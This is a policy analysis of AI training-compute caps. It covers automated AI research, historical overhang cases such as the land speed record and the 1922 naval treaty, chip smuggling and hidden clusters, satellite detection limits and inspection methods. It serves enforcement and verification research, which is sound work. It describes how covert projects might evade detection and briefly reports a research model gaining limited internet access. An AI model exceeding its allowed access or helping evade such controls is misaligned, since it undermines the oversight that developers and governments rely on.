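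Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that experiments near the size of frontier runs matter less. It notes that the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so there is enough compute for fewer and fewer experiments of that size. If progress depended on such experiments, it should have slowed over the past decade.

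This is reasonable evidence, but world supply may be the wrong comparison. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI went from 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million two years later, about fourfold growth each year. That nearly matches the growth of training runs, so leading developers may have lost little of their ability to experiment near the frontier. A fixed cap would make such experiments illegal for the first time.

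### AI systems as researchers

A training-compute cap that doesn't limit inference would still let developers use existing models to do research. If those models could find better methods by themselves, algorithmic progress might speed up under the cap even though the largest training runs had stopped growing.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, asks when such progress would sustain itself without extra chips or people. In his model, AI research consists of many tasks that all need doing. AI systems can improve by becoming able to do more of the tasks, or by producing more research from the same compute. If they only become more efficient, the tasks that still need humans limit progress, and if they only become more versatile, a fixed stock of chips has to cover more and more tasks.

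Progress therefore accelerates only if the returns on efficiency and capability improvements are both above 1. For efficiency, a return of 1 means that each doubling of cumulative research doubles the supply of automated research labour. For capability, it means that each doubling of cumulative research doubles the most research that could get done if such labour were unlimited. Tadepalli estimates a return of 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52). Self-sustaining acceleration occurred in 49% of his simulations.

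The rate of efficiency gains accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about that outcome, more than all the other inputs combined. In the fifth of simulations with the slowest gains, acceleration never occurred, while in the fifth with the fastest gains it occurred 85% of the time. Disagreement about algorithmic progress therefore leads to disagreement about whether acceleration would occur. Tadepalli also leaves out the compute needed for experiments and for training new models. A cap restricts both, so 49% is probably too high for a world under a cap.

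Forethought tried to estimate how tightly experiments would limit automated research. In the economic formula it uses, research compute and research labour complement each other to a degree set by a number ρ. With equal weights on the two and a negative ρ, no supply of AI researchers, however large, could speed up progress by more than a factor of

2^(−1/ρ).

Estimates from manufacturing suggest a ρ of about −0.4, which limits the speed-up to about sixfold. Forethought thinks AI research is more flexible, with a ρ between −0.2 and 0, which would allow at least a 32-fold speed-up. That range is a judgement, because nobody has measured ρ in AI research. Nobody has tested the formula with a millionfold increase in labour either.

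In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. Epoch AI studies AI rather than building it, so the result is only weak evidence about whether models could invent better training methods.

Models can also speed up research without replacing researchers. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at public prices, has recently doubled about every month, though their research output could have grown much less. A cap would still allow this work as long as each experiment stayed below the limit. Unless governments also restricted research, help from AI could offset some of the progress lost when training runs stop growing.

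### Followers with less compute

China is the closest test available of how well a developer short of chips can keep up. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, customs records suggest that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, though they may miss smuggled chips. Huawei's large data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2. There are similar gaps between companies. OpenAI spent $5 billion on research compute in 2024, while MiniMax and Z.ai spent $141 million and $216 million over slightly later twelve-month periods.

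The United States has about seven times as much compute as China, but the gap between their models is much smaller. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January 2026. On tests of hacking ability, the gap was six to seven months in October. Chinese developers make the leading open-weight models, but this is an imperfect measure of the gap between the two countries because Chinese companies may keep their best models private. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a lag of four to seven months corresponds to a factor of about two to four in effective compute.

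Learning from the leader probably explains some of this. Followers can read published research, skip experiments others have already tried and train on the leader's outputs. Anthropic disclosed that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges with its Claude models for distillation. A company that learns this way should need fewer experiments and so can use a larger share of its research compute for final training runs. At MiniMax, 22.6% went to final runs, which fits this explanation, but Z.ai's 12.3% is close to OpenAI's share, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to support a conclusion.

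Companies with somewhat less compute than their rivals have sometimes taken the lead. An internal OpenAI memo put Anthropic's data-centre capacity at the end of 2025 at around 70% of OpenAI's, and Anthropic's cloud bill for that year was just over 40% of OpenAI's. In September 2026, Epoch AI rated Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 three points above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at software engineering, though two points below it overall. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute but led neither ranking. The Chinese companies, which have a far larger compute shortfall, have stayed close behind the leaders but have not overtaken them overall.

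Today's followers chase leaders who keep advancing and showing what works at larger scales. Under a cap, a rogue project could match the leaders more easily because they could not legally scale up further, but they would also stop producing new examples to copy. To surpass them, the project would have to discover for itself how to train models above the cap, and today's leaders spend most of their research compute on that kind of exploration.

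If the project needed to explore as much as OpenAI did, its final run could use only about a tenth of its compute. A 10,000-chip project's lead after a year under the MIRI cap would then fall from 300-fold to about 30-fold, and under a cap of 10^26 FLOP its final run would not reach the limit. Research published before the cap and lawful experiments would spare the project some of this exploration. No one can say how much, because no leading developer has yet had to stop while its rivals continued.

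## Past cases of technologies held back and then released

Nobody has yet imposed a cap on AI training and then lifted it, so the historical evidence has to come from other technologies. Jeffrey Heninger found no examples of overhang in his December 2023 survey for AI Impacts, *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*

### Heninger's survey

Heninger considered technologies that depend heavily on some input, as AI depends on chips and fast vehicles depend on engines. To count as an overhang, a case had to begin with a stop imposed from outside, for example by a war or a law, and not with a stall because the technology's own problems had become harder. The input had to keep improving during the stop, and the technology then had to advance faster than before, back towards its old trend.

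Heninger took his data from 21 case studies in AI Impacts' search for abrupt jumps in technological progress and from the Santa Fe Institute's Performance Curve Database. The database has 135 entries, most of which record a product's cost and output over time. He looked through several hundred graphs for a steady rise, a pause and a rapid recovery, and tried to find the cause of each pause that fitted this pattern. He also tried to think of technologies that governments had banned and later fully legalised.

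The graph for optical cables best fit the pattern of a pause followed by a jump, but the pause had a technical cause. Most generations of cable needed one big design change, while the fourth needed three at once, so it came late and brought a larger gain. Particle accelerators also alternated between slow and fast progress, as each design reached its limits and a new one replaced it.

Prohibition in the United States, which lasted from 1920 to 1933, was the obvious candidate among bans. Industry in general became much more efficient in those years, so alcohol might have become suddenly cheaper afterwards. Heninger found no usable cost data. Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which he took as a sign that costs had not fallen sharply. That is weak evidence, since people may drink less for reasons unrelated to production costs.

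Heninger suggested several reasons why overhangs are rare. One is that governments seldom lift a ban completely. In 1974, for example, the US National Academy of Sciences called a temporary halt to experiments that combine DNA from different organisms. Strict guidelines replaced the halt after a conference at Asilomar in 1975. Scientists have since won some relaxation, but the rules are still tighter than before 1974. Heninger also suggested that a ban drives away investors and students, who may not come back, and takes customers away from the makers of the technology's inputs.

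He added an example from nuclear power. Reactors were getting cheaper to build in the 1960s until tighter safety rules reversed the trend. Advocates say that looser rules could cut costs tenfold, while extending the 1960s trend to the present would predict a millionfold cut. The tenfold cut is only an expectation, since nobody has loosened the rules to test it.

Heninger concluded that an overhang after an AI pause is plausible but should not be the default forecast, and that progress would more likely resume at its old pace or slower. That conclusion applies to a cap that governments lift. If bans tend to become permanent, a sudden jump in progress when the cap ends is less likely, but a rogue project has more years to break the cap.

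### The land speed record

The closest match in the survey was the land speed record. It rose steadily through the 1920s and 1930s, then stopped rising in 1939, when war turned industry to other work. John Cobb raised it once more in 1947, and no one broke his record until August 1963, when Craig Breedlove drove a jet-powered car at 407 miles per hour. By the end of 1965, Breedlove had passed 600 miles per hour. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in land speed records*, the record was rising by 1.8 miles per hour a year just before the second jet car's run in 1964, and by 164 miles per hour a year from then until the end of 1965.

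Engines had improved greatly in the meantime because air forces wanted better ones. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* finds that the air speed record, which had been rising by 16 miles per hour a year, rose by 129 a year from 1956. Heninger notes that private buyers could not easily get a jet engine until after 1958, when the Boeing 707 entered airline service. Breedlove's engine came from an F-86 fighter jet.

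The war stopped progress on the land speed record, engines improved anyway, and the record then rose very fast. The case still fits the overhang argument imperfectly, because the record did not quite return to its old trend and soon stalled again. The war ended in 1945, so it cannot explain most of the 24 years between 1939 and 1963. Low spending probably explains more, since even the most expensive record cars have cost only tens of millions of dollars. Heninger thinks somebody would have fitted a jet engine sooner if more had been at stake. The size of the jump also depends on how the trend is drawn. AI Impacts finds no jump worth more than ten years of earlier progress when it fits a single straight line to the whole history, but finds four, worth between 12 and 25 years each, when it fits separate lines to separate periods.

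The first jet record also broke the rules. The international car-racing federation required four wheels and an engine that drove them, but Breedlove's car had three wheels and a jet engine. The motorcycle federation accepted the record instead, and in December 1964 the two bodies agreed to recognise any vehicle that ran on wheels. Breaking the rule did not immediately bring a large lead. AI Impacts does not count the first jet car as a jump, and it dates the fast growth from the cars that followed. A rogue project that suddenly had many chips might also need several attempts to use them well, though a few racing teams are weak evidence for that.

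### The naval limits of 1922 to 1936

Soon after Heninger published the survey, a commenter suggested the Washington Naval Treaty, a case it had left out. The treaty is the closest precedent for a numerical cap on a military technology. Finke considers it relevant to a compute cap because it set numerical limits on ships that nobody had yet developed.

The five signatories agreed on terms in February 1922 that took effect in August 1923. The *Treaty Between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (His Majesty's Stationery Office, 1924) allowed the United States and the British Empire 525,000 tons each of capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers. Japan could have 315,000 tons, and France and Italy 175,000 each. No capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns above 16 inches in calibre. With a few listed exceptions, no signatory could start building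 a new capital ship until November 1931. Aircraft carriers had their own tonnage limits. Other warships could not exceed 10,000 tons each, but the treaty did not limit their number.

The treaty required members to tell each other when they began and completed replacement ships, but it had no provision for inspections. It also required the United States to call a conference after eight years to consider whether technical progress had made changes to the treaty necessary.

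States quickly made use of what the treaty still allowed. They competed in building cruisers until a treaty signed in London in 1930 limited the cruisers of Britain, the United States and Japan. That treaty also extended the halt in battleship building by five years. The 1922 treaty had also let each country convert two capital ships it would otherwise have had to scrap into large aircraft carriers. The United States converted two, which increased its fleet from one carrier to three.

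Naval Gazing's *Interwar Naval Diplomacy* (2019) describes extensive violations of naval limits by Japan, Italy and Germany (which had a separate agreement with Britain from 1935). A cruiser declared at 10,000 tons might displace 12,000. Japan's Mogami-class cruisers were probably the worst violations (Naval Gazing, 2018).

Historians disagree about how well the treaty worked. Arms Control Wonk (2012) calls the pause in battleship building a fiction, because the competition moved to heavy cruisers and submarines. Naval Gazing considers the treaties a success that stopped an arms race, and argues that they limited even countries that cheated, since a 12,000-ton cruiser was much less of a threat than a 20,000-ton one. Both views fit the evidence, since the first concerns competition in all warships and the second mainly the ships under the cap. Similarly, a training run 20% above a compute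 cap would hardly matter. But the overhang argument is about runs a hundred times above the cap, and a navy could not have hidden a violation on that scale.

Japan objected to the treaty's ratios because its planners thought they needed 70% of an enemy's strength to win in home waters, and the treaty gave them 60%. In *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, Saito explained that Japan wanted to abolish the ratio system. In *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934*, Hull (1934) confirmed that the United States had received Japan's notice ending the treaty that day and that the treaty would stay in force until the end of 1936. The notice came less than 13 years after the signing, though Finke places it at the end of a 24-year period.

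The treaty ended for every member after two years' notice, much longer than the four months Finke proposes for an AI agreement. Japan walked out of the next naval conference, which ran from December 1935 to March 1936 (US State Department, *London Naval Conference, 1935*). The remaining powers dropped the limits on total tonnage but kept limits on the size of individual ships, with clauses that let them respond if a country outside the agreement built larger ones.

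If the cap had created an overhang, shipbuilding should have surged once the cap ended. The table shows the number of American ships in active service, from the Naval History and Heritage Command's *US Ship Force Levels* (2017).

| Date | Battleships | Fleet carriers | Escort carriers | Submarines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 1936 | 15 | 4 | 0 | 49 |
| June 1940 | 15 | 6 | 0 | 64 |
| December 1941 | 17 | 7 | 1 | 112 |
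| December 1943 | 21 | 19 | 35 | 172 |
| August 1945 | 23 | 28 | 71 | 232 |

Three and a half years after the treaty ended, the United States still had 15 battleships, partly because ships take a long time to build. The treaty's replacement schedule allowed three years from laying the keel to completion. The large expansion came after the United States entered the war. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Building Major Combatant Ships World War II* counts 1,323 major combat ships that joined the fleet between December 1941 and October 1945. Even then, the number of battleships stayed far below the 39 of November 1918.

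Funding and politics also held the navy back. In March 1934 Congress authorised construction up to the treaty limits but did not fund it, so the fleet remained below them. According to Naval Gazing, fleets probably would not have been much larger without the treaties, because neither the American nor the British government would have tolerated another arms race.

The commenter who proposed the case thought that carriers showed an overhang clearly. The treaty limited ships but not aircraft, and aircraft had improved greatly by 1941, so each carrier was worth more. If an escort carrier, a smaller type, counts as 0.3 of a fleet carrier, as the commenter assumed, the table shows American carrier strength growing almost sevenfold between December 1941 and August 1945. Naval Gazing replied that any war with Japan would have led the United States to build many ships, and that in peacetime, even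 without any treaties, it would not have had more than 30 fleet carriers by 1945. Better aircraft explain why the navy chose carriers, but the war is enough to explain how many it built.

Before the commenter weighted the carriers, Heninger had checked the total tonnage of many navies since 1865. The figures seemed to show an overhang for the United States between the wars and perhaps for Italy, but not for any other great power. Naval Gazing's author persuaded him not to trust the figures, because they appeared to mix warships with support vessels and active ships with reserves, and some seemed wrong by a factor of ten. Heninger also concluded that a navy's tonnage mostly reflects the international situation and how much a country chooses to spend.

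The dataset may have been the one Crisher and Souva describe in *Power at Sea*, which covers the same years. They say they count only active warships above certain sizes, which does not fit part of the criticism, but they too warn that tonnage does not measure how well a navy would fight. *Power at sea 2.0* (2026) extends the data to 2025 and adds 20 variables, so a new check could separate types of ship. It would still have to distinguish the effects of the treaty's end from those of the approach of war.

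The treaty also offers some evidence about defectors. Japan cheated and then left, but its rivals were free to build from the day it left, and the United States could build far more. Naval Gazing points out that the treaty had allowed Japan much more tonnage relative to the others than its economy could have supported in an open race. A country with less computing power than the United States might value a compute cap for the same reason.

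The naval treaty made its members scrap warships, and whoever wanted more had to spend years building them. Most proposed compute caps, however, would leave the chips in place, so a violator that already owned a large cluster could exceed the limit within days or weeks.

### Inputs that improve anyway

One reader of the survey on the AI Impacts site objected that progress in most technologies is limited by research on the technology itself, so no potential for a later jump builds up when that research stops. The reader argued that AI may instead be limited by compute, which will keep getting cheaper whether or not frontier model developers pause.

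The cases fit this objection fairly well. Progress in optical cables and accelerators depended on better designs of their own, so these cases are weak evidence about a technology whose main input is improving elsewhere. Nuclear power depends heavily on experience of building reactors, and builders lose that experience when construction stops. The land speed record depended on jet engines, which others were improving, and it is the only case in the survey where rapid growth followed a stop with an outside cause. Racing cars were such a small part of the jet engine market that their absence made no difference to engine makers. AI accounts for a much larger share of demand for advanced chips, but a training cap that allowed inference would leave most of that demand in place at first.

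Warships fit the overhang argument less well. Aircraft and engines kept improving while the treaty was in force, yet no immediate surge followed when the limits ended. These improvements made a larger and stronger navy possible, but governments did not pay for one until they expected or were fighting a war. The equivalent for AI would be a cap that ended when few companies wanted to spend billions on a training run. That seems unlikely if models remain profitable, although a long cap might dampen investors' enthusiasm, as Heninger suggests. A cap that collapsed because of a crisis between great powers would look more like 1941, with governments willing to spend almost any amount.

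### The company pauses of 2026

Developers of frontier AI have halted some of their own work, but only briefly. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from scores for its attempts at a task. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a second pause, from September 20 to October 1, in the training and evaluation of its most capable models. This pause followed an incident in which a research model gained limited access to the internet.

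Neither pause can be used to test the overhang argument. In two weeks, the compute of the largest training runs grows by about 6% if it is growing fivefold a year, and effective compute grows by about 9% if it is growing tenfold a year. Even if OpenAI had made up all of this growth at once, nobody could have distinguished the jump from the usual differences between successive models.

The pauses also lacked most features of a cap. They applied only to OpenAI, which could restart when it chose, and no law prevented its competitors from continuing with larger training runs. Two weeks is too short for chip makers or investors to change their plans. A useful test would require several leading developers to halt for a year or more while chips and methods continued to improve.

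### How much a few cases can show

Most of the several hundred graphs are irrelevant, because the question concerns only technologies that stopped for an outside reason while their inputs kept improving. Heninger does not say how many of these there are, and the number may be very small. If there were only five, there would be a one-in-twenty chance that none showed catch-up growth, even if catch-up growth followed 45% of such stops.

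The way Heninger chose the cases could bias the result in either direction. AI Impacts made its 21 case studies while looking for abrupt progress, which should have made an overhang easier to find. But scanning graphs for a clear trend before and after a pause will miss technologies with poor records, including many that governments banned. One commenter suggested studying important expired patents, since a patent limits the use of an input for a fixed term. That could supply many more cases, although a patent restricts only the holder's competitors.

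Secret violations are even less likely to appear in such data. The Soviet Union belonged to the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, but Finke notes that Boris Yeltsin, as president of Russia, later admitted to a violation. This violation is closer to a rogue project than anything in Heninger's survey, but it would not show up in a graph of costs or speed records.

The historical cases are most useful as evidence against the claim that a technology always returns to its old trend after a halt. The naval treaty, for example, ended without an immediate surge in American battleships. The cases give much less reason to expect that a compute cap would end as quietly, because none of them combined a strict cap with a large stock of equipment that its owners could switch to the forbidden use within days.

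## Evidence on whether a secret project could gather the chips

A rogue project needs thousands of advanced chips, enough electricity to run them, and people who know how to train a large model. How easily it could get these secretly depends on who runs it. A government outside the agreement, a member government that cheats, and a private group would start with very different resources, but all would have to draw on the same world supply of chips.

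### Where the chips are

New chips are the easiest to track. According to the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten say that only the Dutch firm ASML makes the lithography machines that can print these chips' fine circuits, and that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory the chips need. New ways of making chips have taken decades to mature, as Barnett points out, so a secret factory is unlikely soon. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that governments could track every new AI chip today and could halt production wherever tracking failed.

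Chips already sold are harder to account for, though a few companies own most of them. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI could name the owners of 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips in its count. It attributed another 1.1 million to China and could not fully break down the other 3.4 million, which belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work would leave about a million chips unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. The true maximum is probably far lower, because chips missing from the records usually have obscure owners rather than secret ones. Knowing who owns a chip doesn't establish where it is, however, and Epoch AI's survey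 of the largest data centres covers sites that hold only 15% of the chips.

Smuggling into China is the best evidence that large numbers of chips can slip past governments. Epoch AI's central estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled in by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's. Public allegations add up to almost 300,000, and two cases make up most of that. Prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting about 141,000 H100-equivalents, and Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, appears to have imported about 111,000 more than its data centres contain. Courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations. Epoch AI's range is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling investigators discover, and the estimate allows for anything from 10%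 to 80%.

The trade has continued despite closer attention. Nusca (2025) reported in *U.S. secretly tracked AI shipments* that the US government had secretly tracked some AI shipments to see whether they ended up in China. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found that restricted Nvidia chips were still arriving there.

These figures are evidence that export controls leak, but not that one project could assemble hundreds of thousands of chips in secret. Much of the known trade went to many separate buyers. It also relied on an open market, which was possible because Chinese law does not forbid selling chips that American law restricts. If China joined an agreement and had to register its chips, that market would be much harder to run, though the chips already sold would remain.

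### How large a site outsiders can see

A large data centre needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size and is visible in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on a test by Joshua Clymer, who built a program to recognise data centres in these images. It found every site in the sample that used more than 10 megawatts, the power needed for about 10,000 H100s, and missed all four smaller ones. The table gives Koopmanschap and Barten's assessment of sites that nobody is trying to hide, with a 2023 estimate of how many data centres in the world are at least as large.

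| Chips (H100-equivalents) | Continuous power | Data centres at least this large | Detection from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | 335 to 1,325 | mostly works |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | roughly 1,325 to 30,000 | much harder |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | 10,000 to 30,000 | no distinctive outward sign |

Electricity records are of limited help in finding a secret site, because smelters, hospitals and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power. Koopmanschap and Barten doubt that anyone could confidently rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult. They acknowledge that the 10,000 figure rests on a single open study and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

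Whether a violation would be visible therefore depends heavily on how high the cap is. Satellites would probably miss a site with 1,000 chips, which could quickly exceed a cap of 10^24 FLOP. Exceeding 10^26 FLOP within a few months would take 10,000 chips, and a site of that size is close to the smallest that outsiders can reliably find. The million chips needed for 10^28 FLOP would use as much electricity as a large power station produces.

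Chips are also becoming more energy-efficient. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts and that performance per watt improves 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, chips made five years later would need about 12 megawatts to provide the same computing power. The lower power draw would help a secret project only if it could obtain new chips, which are the ones governments can track best.

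Recruitment could also expose a secret project. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, estimates that tens of thousands of people, or perhaps only thousands, have skills relevant to frontier development. Barnett thinks a government would struggle to recruit the best of them into a secret programme without colleagues noticing. Scher also guesses that criminalising such research would reduce the effort going into it to 1–10% of its former level, but calls this figure speculative.

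Research leaves far less trace than a large training run. Scher cites a finding that about half of the innovations behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 needed less computing capacity than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. If AI systems learn to do most AI research, a secret project will need few specialists, so watching specialists will reveal much less.

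### States outside the agreement

If the United States and China both joined, the countries that stayed out would have few chips between them. Customs records suggest that about 82% of the AI compute sold since 2022 went to those two countries. The remaining 18% would be about 3.6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and many of those are probably in countries that would join too. But Barnett warns that the number of chips in smaller countries is growing rapidly, and that governments expecting a ban might stockpile chips.

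Many governments could afford a dangerous project. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 for an H100, 10,000 would cost roughly $300 million and 100,000 about $3 billion, before buildings and power. Supply would be the harder problem, since members would refuse to sell outsiders chips or chipmaking machines. MIRI expects an outsider's stock to shrink as chips fail and become obsolete, but that would take years, during which a state that bought early could use its chips.

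MIRI also worries about researchers who move abroad, because few people can advance the frontier and even a handful could matter. Its draft agreement would forbid citizens of member states from assisting prohibited research anywhere, and members would fund safer work for former AI developers. A state outside the agreement could also keep improving its methods until it needed only a small cluster. MIRI thinks a state with little compute would need many years to do this.

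Inspectors have no right to enter a country that has not signed the agreement, so members would have to rely on satellites, intelligence and defectors. But such a country attracts suspicion from the start, and members do not have to prove that it broke a promise before they restrict its trade.

### Members that cheat

A large member state would have the most resources for a secret project, because it would already have chips, power stations, military sites and trained people when the agreement began. Money would hardly limit it. Epoch AI notes that the Apollo programme took about 0.8% of American GDP at its peak, which today would be about $244 billion a year.

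The AI Futures Project has estimated how much compute China could divert if it began a year before an agreement like Plan A. According to a commenter on *Additional research for Plan A*, the project estimated that a competent effort could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (an 80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The median is 1.5 million H100-equivalents. At the optimistic speeds used earlier, that many chips could complete a 10^28 FLOP run in about eleven weeks. One of the scenario's authors replied that the figure does not account for the chance of discovery later. The estimate also comes from a model rather than an observed programme, and it applies to a future world with far more chips than today's.

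The estimate covers only Chinese cheating. An American project could draw on a much larger stock of chips, but most of those chips belong to a few well-known companies whose staff, customers and shareholders might notice if many of the chips stopped earning money.

Military sites are a serious gap in any count of chips. ETO's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, an analysis of thousands of Chinese military procurement documents, finds that China's armed forces are acquiring advanced American chips. Barnett expects that some governments would refuse to count the chips at such sites. Even a government with no secret AI programme would struggle to prove it had none without opening its bases to a rival. Satellite images, power records and suppliers' paperwork could give some reassurance, though less than a visit would.

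### Companies and criminal groups

The leading AI companies have plenty of chips and skilled people, but they are well known, and Scher describes them as generally law-abiding. The main risk is that one of them would use declared chips for a forbidden training run, so inspectors would need to check what its data centres were doing rather than search for them. A company could hardly hide a large run from a competent host government for long unless that government helped, in which case a member state would be cheating.

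Criminal groups and small groups of believers would have to buy or rent chips. Private smugglers have allegedly moved more than 100,000 H100-equivalents in a single scheme, but to resell them. A group that kept the chips would have to pay for them without the resale income, and find power, space and engineers. Sellers also sometimes check on large buyers. One broker's $120 million order for a Chinese appliance company was large enough to trigger a mandatory on-site inspection by Nvidia.

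A private group could more plausibly break a low cap. A thousand H100s, enough to exceed 10^24 FLOP, cost about $30 million, but the resulting model would probably be weaker than many that anyone can already download. Scher expects poorly funded researchers to advance either slowly or through an entirely new approach to AI. Small groups therefore become more dangerous later, if better methods make it possible to train a dangerous model on a small cluster.

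### How the task gets harder over time

*The Closing Window*, by Barnett of MIRI, describes fifteen ways governments could become unable to restrain AI even if they wanted to. It sorts them into four groups and assesses how hard each of the fifteen would be to undo.

| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of hardware | none | losing track of existing chips; losing track of new production | defeat of the monitoring equipment |
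| Training limits | continued algorithmic progress; new kinds of AI, or models that gain dangerous abilities by running for longer | training across many small sites; failed research restrictions | none |
| Dangerous models | training one; releasing one; releasing one that can act on its own | none | none |
| Politics | none | public dependence on AI; changes in world politics | companies' influence; states that refuse inspections; weak deterrence |

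The ratings are one researcher's judgement, and some of the boundaries are loose. For example, Barnett says elsewhere in the paper that a very wide spread of chips might also be irreversible in practice. But the pattern makes sense, because governments can in principle find a hidden building years later but cannot make everyone forget a published method or prove that nobody has kept a copy of a model.

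Algorithmic progress makes a cap especially hard to enforce because governments must both lower the cap and look for ever smaller sites. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a training run that takes 100,000 chips today would need about 11,000 in two years and 1,200 in four to finish in the same time. Satellites would probably miss a site with 1,200 chips, whereas one with 100,000 is difficult to hide.

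Training across many small sites would weaken the controls in a similar way, since each site might be too small to require monitoring. Companies and independent groups are publishing research on this kind of training. Possible responses include lowering the size limit and gathering more intelligence, both of which would make the agreement more intrusive.

Barnett advises acting before anyone knows it is necessary, because nobody can say in advance how much hardware or progress would be too much. Governments could start by locating existing chips, encouraging small users to rent chips in large data centres instead of buying them, and keeping chip-making equipment in few countries. Most of these steps would be useful even without a cap. But the advice depends on the assumption that the benefits of restraining AI may one day outweigh the drawbacks, which opponents of a cap dispute.

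### Inspection methods and their readiness

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: stopping people from using known chips to break the rules, bringing new chips under control, and finding hidden ones. The eight proposals they compare focus most on known chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to be the first task to fail as smaller clusters become dangerous. If governments tracked all new chips, they would have to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement began, because no new chips could reach a secret site afterwards.

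Inspectors could use simple methods to monitor known chips. If the owner lets them in, they could count the chips in a data centre and install cameras straight away, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They could also confirm that a cluster is switched off. It is harder to check that owners who keep running existing models aren't training new ones. Inspectors might measure power use and network traffic, rerun samples of the work an owner has declared, or rely on reporting functions built into the chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists protection against tampering by a well-resourced state among the unsolved problems.

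Engineers are now testing some of these ideas. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the firm's own pilot, which reruns work from a rack of Nvidia chips. It also describes a test site where the startup Lucid Computing lets a government-funded team attack its equipment and publish the results, including failures. Amodo makes such equipment, so it stands to benefit if the field succeeds. In 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP) was still recommending that the United States build a first fully verifiable data centre and fund verification research, which suggests that nothing is ready to police a treaty between rivals.

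Enforcing restrictions on research requires other tools. Scher lists 28, ranging from interviews and search warrants to AI systems that read a company's code. Whistleblowing and ordinary intelligence work could start soonest and would probably be the best ways to find covert projects. Scher suggests copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Another proposal is to check all training code on monitored clusters for unfamiliar methods, so that a secret project could not use a large lawful data centre to scale up its discoveries. The check would have no effect on a project with its own hidden chips, and Scher considers secret data centres the most difficult problem.

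No single method of detection has to work perfectly, because a secret project would have to evade several. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes six largely independent layers of checks. If a violator had an even chance of getting past each of three independent checks, it would get past all three only one time in eight. Real checks are less independent than this, because a state good enough at secrecy to defeat one is more likely to defeat the others.

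### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear inspections show that rivals can accept intrusive checks for decades. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) reports that all but ten states have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. These states must declare how much nuclear material they have and where, even if they use it only to generate electricity. International inspectors then compare measurements taken at the declared sites with the accounts, check the layout of the buildings and install surveillance equipment. An inventory of AI chips could work in much the same way. Barnett adds that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to inspections of their nuclear sites despite deep distrust.

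Inspectors have been much better at watching declared sites than at finding undeclared ones. Iraq pursued a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while inspectors visited its declared facilities, and they learned its full extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. The Chemical Weapons Convention tried to close this gap by letting members demand a short-notice inspection of any site, which the inspected country cannot refuse. Scher notes that no member has ever demanded one. MIRI's draft relies on a similar right, with inspections within 24 hours, so getting countries to demand inspections may be harder than giving them the legal power to do so.

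AI is also harder to police than nuclear weapons in some ways. The amount of uranium or plutonium needed for a bomb stays roughly constant, while the number of chips needed for a given AI capability keeps falling. Chips have many lawful uses, and AI research leaves few physical traces apart from the chips. But chips are easier to control than uranium in one respect, because a few factories make almost all advanced chips, while uranium is mined in many countries.

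### Acting on a discovery

Most detailed plans for a response, including MIRI's steps from sanctions to force, come from researchers, not governments. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that even without a treaty, states would sabotage any rival that seemed about to dominate the world through AI. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and believe it already describes relations between the AI powers. To keep the threat stable, they recommend that governments build data centres far from cities and announce in advance how they would escalate.

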